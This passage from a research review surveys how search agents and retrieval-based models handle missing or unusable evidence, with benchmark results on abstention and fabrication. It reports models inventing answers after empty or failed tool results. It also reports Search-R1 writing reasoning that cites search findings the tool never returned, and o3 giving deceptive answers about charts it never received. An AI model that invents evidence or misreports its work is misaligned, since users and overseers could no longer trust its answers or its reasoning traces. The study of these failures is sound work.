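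Setiawan's results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues if models go wrong mainly when a passage contains something they can copy as an answer. Wang and colleagues' passages always contained a wrong value of the kind the question asked for, whereas Setiawan's unedited passages shared a subject with the question but many probably contained nothing that looked like an answer. The instructions also differed. When Wang and colleagues told their models to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise abstain, near-miss answers, which come from the wrong year, place or entity, fell from 29% to 15%, and abstentions rose to 78%.

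### The right record among similar ones

Company archives often hold many versions of the same document, so a search may return the right one along with others that resemble it. In November 2026 the AI vendor Seekr published a test of this problem using US Treasury financial statements. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results for two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, on 80 questions.

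| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B correct | Qwen2.5-72B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

With the similar statements added, Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen gave four fewer. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and concluded that the models had sometimes drawn on another year's statement, even though they also had the right one. These numbers are small and come from one kind of document. Seekr also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it argues on its blog that companies need to see every influence on an AI system's output.

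The last row matters more for abstention. Most of that drop occurred because the search selected the wrong record. As a result, the model often received a statement for the wrong year and should have said that it could not answer. Yet 63% of the answers Llama gave, and 70% of Qwen's, were wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that adding the right passage to the near-miss passage cut near-miss answers from 29% to below 1%. Each of their passages was a single statement that explicitly gave its year or place. In a financial statement, the year may be in a heading far from the figure, which probably makes the mistake more likely.

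### Where the unsupported answer comes from

The evidence is strongest for copying. In Wang and colleagues' questions, two of the wrong options were values of the same kind as the right answer but did not appear in the passage. Models chose one of these less than 2% of the time, but chose the value in the passage 29% of the time. If the passage had merely confused the models, they should have spread their errors more evenly.

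The same thing happens within a single line of a table. Nandula examined 944 wrong answers that came with a genuine quotation, all to questions whose answer was on the pages. In 30% of them, the model had found the right line but taken the figure for another period or column. One model, asked for a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives in 2025, gave −2,874 instead of the correct figure next to it, 3,145. Most of the other errors were mistakes of scale, such as giving thousands instead of millions.

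Models also fill gaps from memory. On Joren and colleagues' larger question sets, the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Sometimes the whole answer came from memory, and in other cases the passages supplied one part and the model added the rest. One question asked what role an actress who had starred in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model had to supply the role from memory.

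This kind of mixture is hard to notice in a company setting. For example, a contract might say that German law governs it but give no deadline for claims, and a model could add the general legal deadline it learned in training.

Memory does little to stop a model from repeating a wrong answer in a passage, at least in small models. Across all of Setiawan's prompts and methods, about 60% of the answers to edited passages repeated the planted answer, and only 4% matched the original, correct one. The remaining 36% matched neither, and could have come from memory or from something else in the passages.

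A third explanation, that models treat missing information as a "no", has the least evidence. The Green Fields answer is a clear case, because the model had no information about fundraising but stated that the company had raised nothing. Common test designs tend to hide this error. Setiawan left yes-or-no questions out of one of the two question sets, and Wang and colleagues offered no option such as "none".

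Tests that include yes-or-no questions can reward a model for answering "no" when the passages don't mention the subject. One of Joren and colleagues' examples asks whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year. Most years have none, so a model that finds no mention of one and answers "no" will usually be marked correct. The same behavior is dangerous when an employee asks whether a contract contains a penalty clause and the search has returned only five passages from an 80-page document.

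### Whether the model registers that the answer is missing

Some evidence on whether models detect a missing answer comes from experiments on their internal features. In research published in March 2025 on the default "I don't know" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. It did not recognise the name and declined to answer. Artificially switching on the features that normally signal a familiar subject was enough to make it fabricate an answer, that Batkin plays chess.

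In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a direction in two open models that distinguishes questions a given passage can answer from those it can't. A direction is a particular pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Strengthening or removing this pattern changed how often the models abstained. Models can therefore carry a usable signal that the answer is missing, but they may still answer despite it.

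Behavioural tests suggest that models often fail to notice that a passage doesn't apply, and sometimes use its answer even when they do notice. Wang and colleagues asked their models, in a separate request, whether each near-miss passage applied to the question. The models recognised that it did not in only 62% of cases, even though each passage stated its year, place or entity. When a model failed to notice the mismatch, it gave the passage's answer 66% of the time. When it did notice, it still gave that answer 20% of the time. Because the two requests were separate, a model may have noticed the mismatch when asked about it but missed it when answering.

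Longer inputs appear to widen the gap between finding information and using it. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) asked models for investment judgements on companies whose filings disclosed a risk, and added between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. With enough added text, the disclosure no longer measurably affected the judgement, although the models could still find it when asked. More capable models needed more added text before this happened. In the Polish example, a model might correctly reply "Germany" when asked which country the schedule covers, and still answer "ten years" when asked about Poland.

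## Experiments on agents whose searches or tools come back empty

A search agent has more options than the models in those experiments. When its results are poor, it can reword the query, try another source or stop. Whether it abstains therefore depends on what its tools return and what it does next. Researchers study this by deleting answers from an index, breaking tools on purpose, or asking questions that no search could answer.

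### Deleting the answers from an index

Chandradevan and colleagues tested seven agents with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They used 257 questions that people had typed into Google and 300 that require facts from two articles. Every agent answered each question once with the complete index and once with the answer removed. A filter removed the answer by deleting all passages from the articles that supplied it, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained it. The search tool returned the next best passages instead, so the results didn't show that anything was missing.

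Each agent could search up to eight times, and all but one had instructions to write "unknown" if they could not answer. Yet Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to 82% of the unanswerable questions. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate agent on the complete index, gave wrong answers to 51%. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the scoring matched expected words and marked some correct answers as wrong.

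The agents copied words from an irrelevant passage in about 65% of their wrong answers. Copying was also the main source of errors when researchers chose the passages, so letting an agent run its own searches does not remove the problem.

### Telling the agent that nothing was found

The researchers then replaced the irrelevant passages with a short message that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. The tool sent this message after every search when the answer was missing and never when it was present, so the message could not reduce accuracy on answerable questions. No real search tool can do this so reliably (the section on remedies covers how close they come), so the experiment measures only how agents react to a perfect warning.

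The table shows how often each agent abstained on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two question sets. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

| Agent | Ordinary search | Ordinary search, with an extra instruction in the system prompt | "Nothing found" message | Message that also suggests answering "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
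| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 5% |

For the first three agents, the message raised average abstention from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. These agents could already abstain, but rarely did when they had passages to work from. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstention rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

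The wording affected the agents that responded. On average, the same three agents abstained about 79% of the time when the tool returned an empty list or just the code NULL_RESULT, 84% with the explanation, and 92% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". When the tool returned the usual passages below a warning that they might be irrelevant, the agents abstained only 29% of the time, barely more than with no warning. This is discouraging for any product that displays a low-confidence label but still gives the model the text.

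An extra sentence in the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" unless the results contained evidence. It did little for the first three agents, raising their average to 32%, but it worked better than the tool's message on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. This may be because the extra sentence forbids answering from memory and the tool's message does not.

Even so, the instruction helped Opus 5.5 less than the table suggests. Abstention rose by about 20 percentage points, but 16 of those points came from questions the model had answered correctly from memory without the instruction. Wrong answers fell by only four points, to 47%. For Sonnet 5.5, wrong answers fell by six points and correct answers by three. Chandradevan and colleagues tested the message and the instruction together only on the Qwen models, so it is unclear whether the combination would work on the newer Claude models.

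### Agents that answer without evidence

After the "nothing found" message, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered 39% of the unanswerable questions correctly and another 43% incorrectly. They had received no passage that supported any of these answers, so a user could not have told the correct ones from the incorrect ones by looking for evidence. Sonnet 5.5 also ended about a quarter of its runs without a final answer, with or without the message, so its low abstention rate makes it seem to have guessed somewhat more often than it did.

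In response to the message, Sonnet 5.5 doubled its searches on the Google questions from about two to four, while Opus 5.5 made no more than before. The Claude models also often searched for an answer they already suspected. In a company's files, such a search could be misleading, because an agent that suspects the Polish retention period is ten years and searches for "ten years" will probably find a document containing those words.

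Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to search with rewards only for answers that matched the reference, failed in a more troubling way. When the tool reported that it had found nothing, the model searched more often and then answered anyway. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer, its written reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned. For example, after four "nothing found" messages in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius".

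That statement is true of the characters in *Hamlet*, but the search had not found it. Someone checking the agent's work by reading its reasoning would think the search had succeeded, so a company would need to keep the tool's own record of its results.

### Failures that a tool reports and failures it hides

With Wikipedia questions, researchers can't tell whether an agent is guessing or remembering. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented data. Its 1,024 test items require exact values, such as a bank balance, a stock level or a patient's blood test result, from 16 fictional internal systems. The model had to call a tool that always returned something unusable, and calling it again produced the same result.

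A second model classified the replies. It counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value the tool's result could not support, or declined for a false reason, such as claiming to have no access to balances when the tool provides them. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, on the 688 items where the tool was supposed to provide the requested value. Gemini's instructions were to base its answer on the tool's result.

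| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| Success, with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success, but without the field that holds the value | 14.0% |
| Success, with an empty result | 8.1% |
| Success, but cut off before the value | 3.5% |
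| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 0.0% |

The model always reported the failure when the tool returned an error, but when the tool reported success, the model often failed to recognize on its own that the value was unusable.

The 45.3% is less alarming than it sounds because the test counts repeating an unusable value as a fabrication. "The current balance is [REDACTED]" counts the same as an invented sum, though an employee would immediately notice the redaction. The rows for empty and outdated results are closer to document search, but each covers only 86 replies, so 8.1% is seven replies. Only one of the 5,111 replies across the study's conditions gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

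The instruction to rely on the tool appears to have made dishonest replies more common. Their overall rate was 14.10% with the instruction and 10.17% without it, and fabrication also rose with the instruction in all three other models the researchers tested. Many companies give their agents a similar instruction to answer from the documents. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

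They added a short instruction to the prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. The prompt listed empty, redacted and unreadable results as failures. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 of the 688 replies improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%.

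The status line also helped, though less, when the researchers added it to the prompts of existing frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Software can also read the line, and more than 99% of replies marked FAILED were honest. But a company would also need the model to write OK when the tool has worked. Every item in this benchmark involved a failure, so a model that always wrote FAILED and declined would have scored perfectly. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how many false refusals the line would cause.

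This remedy is also harder to apply to document search. A database usually returns an error when it times out, but a retriever that returns the German schedule has worked as designed and reports success. The model would have to recognise the near-miss passage itself before writing FAILED. The agent also gets no error when a permission filter has removed the right document.

### Incomplete results and repeated attempts

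Agents usually combine several tools, and a gap in one result can carry through to the final answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail. In most tasks that used data, the agent could still reach the right answer by another route. Across 2,100 runs, the agents got the right answer in 45.6%, reported failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. The last figure ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

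Agents fabricated answers most often when a tool returned only part of the data. They did so in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% when the system denied them permission. One agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Because every row it used was genuine, this kind of error is hard to find by checking the answer against its source.

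Kaynar and colleagues kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, to confirm that this content affected how often agents fabricated answers. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial.

The figure for empty results is more than twice the 8.1% that Sethi and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different models and counted different things. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value from one tool, while these tasks had several steps. The graders here also counted any wrong final answer as a fabrication, even if it came from a mistake elsewhere in the task. An agent could also read an empty result as zero and keep calculating. The gap is a reason not to treat either number as a general rate for empty searches.

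Fabrication was also more common in runs with little retrying. Where a failure was permanent, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried three or more times. But a tool that returns half the data does not visibly fail, so those runs tend to fall into the low-retry group, and their high fabrication rate raises the group's rate. When the tool refused access outright, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents should retry more.

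Retrying also seldom led to a right answer. Agents that tried three or more times were correct in 10.9% of runs and reported failure in 82.2%. Repeated attempts seem mainly to indicate that an agent has recognised a failure. When the data was partial or garbled, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, apparently because they assumed the first result was complete.

The results of two changes to the agents fit this explanation. When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before each step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall, but did not help when the data were incomplete (38% without the instruction and 40% with it), presumably because agents cannot report a gap they haven't noticed.

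Adding a stronger model to supervise the agents and software to check their figures against the tools' output reduced fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers to 56.3%. This combination also helped least with incomplete results, where fabrication fell only to 32.1%. The supervisor began its review only after an error appeared, and incomplete results produced no error.

### Questions that no search can settle

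Some questions have no answer even when the tools work well. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions, each requiring two to five steps, one of which is impossible. The fact may be unknown, the question may rest on a false premise, or it may leave out a necessary detail. A company equivalent would be "Who audits the supplier that our Norwegian subsidiary bought in 2023?" at a company with no Norwegian subsidiary. These questions are themselves flawed, unlike those in the index-deletion experiment, where only the evidence was missing.

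Ten models answered the questions both without search and with up to eight searches of Wikipedia. To succeed, a model had to decline, ask for clarification or point out the flaw, and give the right reason. The highest success rate with search was 42.9%. Search lowered the score of nine of the ten models, as the following selection shows.

| Model | Without search: succeeded / answered anyway | With search: succeeded / answered anyway / ran out of searches |
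|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41% / 53% | 43% / 51% / 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% / 47% | 27% / 47% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% / 69% | 25% / 73% / 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% / 64% | 17% / 35% / 47% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26% / 72% | 16% / 33% / 51% |

Eight of the ten models answered flawed questions less often with search than without it, so the lower scores do not mean that search made most models fabricate more. Many of these eight models' runs used all eight searches and ended without a reply, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Xie and colleagues did not ask for an answer when the searches ran out. A commercial product usually has to show the employee something, and Microsoft's agent for company files must respond after 15 rounds. The results could be very different if the models had to reply after their last search.

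Scores also depended on the kind of flaw in the question. Every model did best on questions with false premises, scoring from 17% to 59%. In these cases, a search can turn up text that contradicts the question. The models did worst on questions that left out a detail, and none scored above 12%. For example, an employee might ask for "the retention period" without naming a country. An agent that assumes Germany without saying so will give a well-sourced answer, but the employee may have meant another country.

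A flaw was also harder to handle when it came before the last step of the question. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 39% of questions whose last step was impossible, 17% when the first step was, and 8% when a middle step was. In the earlier cases, the remaining steps gave it something plausible to continue with.

Finding evidence of the flaw did not always stop a model from answering. In 118 of GLM-5.1's runs, a retrieved document showed why the question had no answer, but in 42% of those runs the model kept searching and then answered anyway. When models declined, 85% to 98% of their replies gave the right reason, depending on the model. The requirement to name the flaw therefore explains little of the low scores, unlike in *RefusalBench*.

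### Training models to report missing material

Newer models are better at reporting some failures, at least the obvious ones. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model, describes a test based on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The testers deleted the images and asked the questions anyway. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a deceptive response, such as an answer about a chart it had never received, in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. When web browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

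OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for such situations. It gave the model tasks with disabled tools, error codes and missing content, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not complete them. The training evidently worked on tests that resembled it, but the improvement was far smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of unanswerable questions. On that benchmark, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

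The trend has continued since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which a task would normally need a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI describes this test as very simple, and a missing tool or image is much easier to detect than a missing fact.

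### Public questions and private documents

The index-deletion experiment is the closest of these tests to document search, but its use of Wikipedia is a serious limitation, because Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 could often ignore an empty search and still be right. The experiment doesn't show how the models would behave with private documents. They might abstain far more often, or they might keep answering and be wrong nearly every time.

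One result weakly supports the first possibility. After the "nothing found" message, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 34% of the Google questions and 80% of the two-article questions. It answered 17% of the Google questions correctly from memory, but only 4% of the two-article questions, so it may have relied more on the tool's message when it knew less. However, the two sets differ in other ways, and Opus 5.5 abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions in each.

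Sethi and colleagues used fictional records, so a model could not have answered from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave dishonest replies to some plainly empty results, which shows that a model can make up an answer without knowing anything about the subject. The study did not include the newest models, so it gives little indication of how they would behave.

The 82% and 51% error rates also come from a carefully selected set of questions, so a company's own rate could be higher or lower. To make automatic scoring reliable, Chandradevan and colleagues excluded questions whose answer was yes or no, a year or any other bare number. Employees ask many such questions, about deadlines, amounts and whether a contract contains a certain clause. The researchers also kept a question only if no other highly ranked passage contained its answer, which left 257 of the 2,837 Google questions they started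 with.

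## Tests on simulated companies and generated document collections

Deleting an answer from Wikipedia does not remove it from a model's memory, and researchers may overlook a passage that still contains it. Some researchers therefore invent a company and generate its files. No model can have learned these records beforehand, and because the researchers decide what happened at the company, they also know what did not happen.

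Another reason, given in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), is that no company could publish a large, varied collection of its real files without exposing confidential information.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026), a small Japanese benchmark, uses questions about fictional companies, products and people so that models cannot answer from memory. Three people wrote 54 questions, then made an unanswerable version of each by removing the supporting documents and leaving only passages that shared keywords with the question. The two versions differ only in the evidence, so a model that answers both must be guessing on one of them. Larger projects apply the same method to whole simulated companies.

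### A simulated software company

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HERB, a benchmark from the business software company Salesforce that simulates a software company with 530 employees and 30 products. Its 39,190 items include 33,632 messages in the workplace chat program Slack, 3,562 pull requests (proposed code changes), 400 documents and 321 meeting transcripts.

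The researchers first wrote 41 templates for questions employees commonly ask, such as who reviewed a planning document or which customer has the most unresolved bugs. They then designed sequences of work that would spread the answers across chats, meetings and documents, and had language models write the text. This produced 815 answerable questions.

The 699 unanswerable questions use the same templates, applied to products whose simulated history lacks the evidence needed to answer them. For example, the team planning a product called CRM Analytics never discusses its competitors, but the agent is asked to find the links to competitors' product demonstrations that the team shared. Teams working on other products did share such links, so a search can easily return similar passages about the wrong product.

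Choubey and colleagues tested eight models in the same type of agent. The agent could search the text, look up employees, customers, pull requests and links, and make up to 20 tool calls. They also tested GPT-4o with simpler search methods and with no documents.

| System | Average score on answerable questions (out of 100) | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no documents | 4.6 | 88.70% |
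| GPT-4o, one combined keyword and vector search | 20.6 | 25.32% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 33.0 | 23.03% |
| Agent with Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 57.22% |
| Agent with o4-mini | 28.5 | 6.01% |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 63.66% |
| Agent with Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3 | 40.06% |
| Agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 19.0 | 34.33% |

A model that has no documents should nearly always abstain, so 88.70% is not a target. GPT-4o still failed to abstain on about 79 questions about a company it knew nothing about. It got no credit on questions about employees, customers or links, which confirms that it could not answer them from memory. It averaged 18 points out of 100 on open questions, such as those about a product's weaknesses, presumably because sensible guesses about software sometimes overlap with the facts invented for the company.

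Giving GPT-4o search results cut the share of unanswerable questions it recognised by more than 60 percentage points. Some of that drop may have come from answering more questions, but the agents' results show that answering well and recognising unanswerable questions need not conflict. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-highest score on both, while o4-mini answered about as well as Maverick but recognised almost none of the unanswerable questions.

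The search method also made a large difference. With HippoRAG 2, which organises documents as a network of linked facts, GPT-4o recognised 52% of unanswerable questions, compared with 29% with plain vector search. It also scored slightly higher on answerable questions (17.2 against 16.8).

In another experiment, the researchers gave the models all the files about the relevant product instead of making them search. Seven of the eight models then recognised more unanswerable questions than when they had to search those files as agents. GPT-4o's rate rose from 29% to 60% and o4-mini's from 7% to 33%. That makes sense, since a model with all the files has better grounds for concluding that something is missing than one that has seen 20 search results. Even so, the best of the eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed 39% of the unanswerable questions.

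The agent's design probably lowered its scores. Whenever another model judged the agent's reply unsatisfactory, the software ran a single search and answered from the results. A correct abstention can easily look unsatisfactory, so this step may have replaced some abstentions with guesses. With up to 20 attempts instead of one, the GPT-4o agent's score on answerable questions rose from 33 to 37, but its recognition of unanswerable questions fell from 23% to 19%. A company that makes its agent try again after every "not found" could see the same effect.

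All eight models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates describe systems several generations behind those now on sale.

### Twenty questions without an error

A newer model did far better in a test on a different simulated company. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, most of whom work at the enterprise search company Onyx, generated 511,962 documents for a fictional technology company called Redwood Inference. The documents include chats, emails, support tickets, sales records and meeting transcripts. They do not contain the answers to 20 of the benchmark's 500 questions.

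GPT-5.4 handled all 20 correctly with keyword search, with vector search, and with an agent that explored the files using command-line tools for up to ten minutes per question.

A perfect score on 20 questions is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the model's true failure rate on such questions is *p*. The chance that it makes no mistakes in 20 independent questions is (1 − *p*)²⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

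(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

A model that invents answers to about 14% of unanswerable questions would get a perfect score on a 20-question test one time in 20. At a company whose employees ask 1,000 such questions a year, that rate would mean about 140 invented answers. The three search methods all used the same 20 questions and the same model, so their results do not count as a sample of 60 questions. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 questions without an error.

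The other 480 questions could provide much more evidence about abstention. With vector search, which retrieved 46% of the documents the questions needed, GPT-5.4 answered 51% of all 500 questions correctly. In many of the roughly 240 failures, the retrieved passages must have lacked the answer. But Sun and colleagues score each reply as correct or incorrect, so a false refusal and a fabrication count the same. Sorting those failures into false refusals and fabrications would test abstention on a sample about ten times as large.

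### Why the two results differ

Chance cannot explain the gap between the two benchmarks. If GPT-5.4 recognised unanswerable questions only as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in HERB, it would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance (0.6366²⁰) of getting all 20 right. The gap must come from the models, the questions or how the researchers ran the tests.

GPT-5.4 is more than a year newer than most of the models in HERB, which probably explains part of the gap. But on HopRefusalBench, where one step of a multi-step question is impossible, GPT-5.4 answered about seven in ten questions instead of abstaining.

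The two groups also wrote their questions differently. For Redwood Inference, a language model read a group of related documents and wrote a natural question that they came close to answering but did not. The Polish retention question is an example, and a careful reader can see the mismatch by comparing the question with the documents.

Many of HERB's questions instead ask for a list or a count, such as which company reported the most bugs that turned out not to need fixing. No single passage shows that such an answer is missing. An agent has to search many chats and meetings, and it may include any loosely matching name it finds. The wording also implies that there is something to find, as when the agent is told to find the links that a team shared. For some of these questions, "none" would arguably be a better reply than "the documents do not say", since the files are supposed to contain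 the team's whole history.

Neither benchmark guarantees that the answers are absent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check every one of half a million documents. If an unread document answered one of the 20 questions, GPT-5.4 would have earned credit for wrongly refusing to answer it. In HERB, a language model wrote the messages, and it could have mentioned a competitor's demonstration that the researchers had not planned.

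Grading may also matter, because GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers about Redwood Inference, and models can score their own work too highly. Running GPT-5.4 on HERB would be the simplest way to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the questions.

Measurements of document similarity suggest that near-miss passages are a bigger problem in company files than on the public web. Sun and colleagues compared sampled documents with their ten nearest neighbours, using the vectors that a search system uses. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 for the simulated company, 0.83 for a selection of Onyx's own files and 0.69 for a collection of web pages. Real company documents can therefore be as similar to one another as the simulated ones, although the comparison covers only one real company. As the researchers enlarged the simulated collection from 5,000 documents to its full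 size, the neighbours became more similar, and both keyword and vector search found fewer of the right documents.

### Documents generated from a database

The AI company Kamiwaza uses a method called RIKER, which gives a much firmer guarantee that an answer is missing from the documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes how the software first fills a database with invented people, companies, dates and amounts, then inserts them into templates for leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. No language model writes any of the text, so no unplanned facts can get in. The same people appear consistently across the documents. For example, a sales agent who closed a lease also has a staff evaluation.

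The database serves as the answer key, so software can check replies without a human or another model as judge. To test for fabrication, RIKER asks about people or companies whose names appear nowhere in the documents, or about an optional detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no clause about pets. The missing deposit is closer to the Polish example, because the right kind of document exists but lacks the fact. An unused name should be easier to handle, since a model only has to detect that it never occurs. The published rates combine the two types of question.

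Roig's early results also illustrate the problem with small samples. GLM-4.5 fabricated no answers on about 11 such questions, each asked eight times, but with so few questions, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%. On four larger sets of 150 questions, it fabricated answers 2.1% of the time. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 41% on the small set to 20% on the larger ones. The paper is inconsistent about the length of the documents in the larger test, so length may explain part of either change.

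### How fabrication changes with the amount of text

A much larger follow-up study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Roig placed the documents directly in the model's input instead of having it search, so poor retrieval could not cause wrong answers. The inputs were 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, and each model answered every set of questions eight times at each of four settings.

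The table shows how often selected models fabricated answers to questions whose answers were not in the documents. Each figure comes from whichever setting and hardware produced the fewest fabrications, so a company that had not tuned the model would probably see more.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
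| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

At 32,000 tokens, only seven of the 35 models fabricated answers less than 10% of the time, and the median rate was about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded 10%. But only 11 models could take that much text, and GLM 4.5, the best at the shorter lengths, was not one of them, so the result does not show that 10% is a lower limit for all models.

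The increase may come from the number of similar documents, which grows with the length of the input, rather than directly from the amount of text. In Roig's first study, the shortest collection had 10 leases and the longest had 60, so a model asked about a missing lease had six times as many similar ones to confuse it with in the longest collection. Because length and the number of similar leases rose together, the study cannot separate their effects.

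A company should test a model with as much text as its agent will use, because a search agent that opens several long documents can build up a very long input. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at 32,000 tokens, but at 200,000 it fabricated answers to more than two thirds of these questions.

The study did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025. The percentages are a baseline for the open models of that time, not for the best products now available.

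### Finding facts and inventing them

RIKER also measures how often models find facts that the documents do contain. Roig describes this skill and resistance to fabrication as distinct and only weakly related. The published results support the claim that they are distinct better than the claim that they are weakly related. Across all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, the correlation between the share of facts found and the fabrication rate is about −0.7, so models that found more facts generally invented fewer.

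Much of that relationship comes from the weakest models, which did badly on both. It is much less useful for choosing between good models, as these best results at 32,000 tokens show.

| Model | Facts found | Fabricated when there was no answer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | 98.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

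GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B found almost the same share of facts, but Llama fabricated answers nearly 15 times as often. Tests with only answerable questions would have given them similar scores. Model size did not reliably predict fabrication either, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fabricated more than both the 8-billion and the 405-billion versions. Roig suggests that developers' training choices explain the differences between model families. This fits the evidence that post-training affects abstention, but the study did not vary the training.

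### The temperature setting

Developers often try to reduce fabrication by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. At zero, the model always picks the word with the highest predicted probability. Many companies use zero for factual work, hoping that less randomness will make answers more accurate.

Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at temperature 0 in 42 combinations and at a higher temperature in the other 48. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase fabrication for most models.

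The numbers do not support that conclusion well. Zero was compared with three higher temperatures, so if temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would come out lowest about 75% of the time. That happened in only 53% of cases. Zero was therefore the best setting more often than chance would predict, though in fewer than half the combinations. The best temperature seems to depend on the model, and the choice of model matters far more than the temperature.

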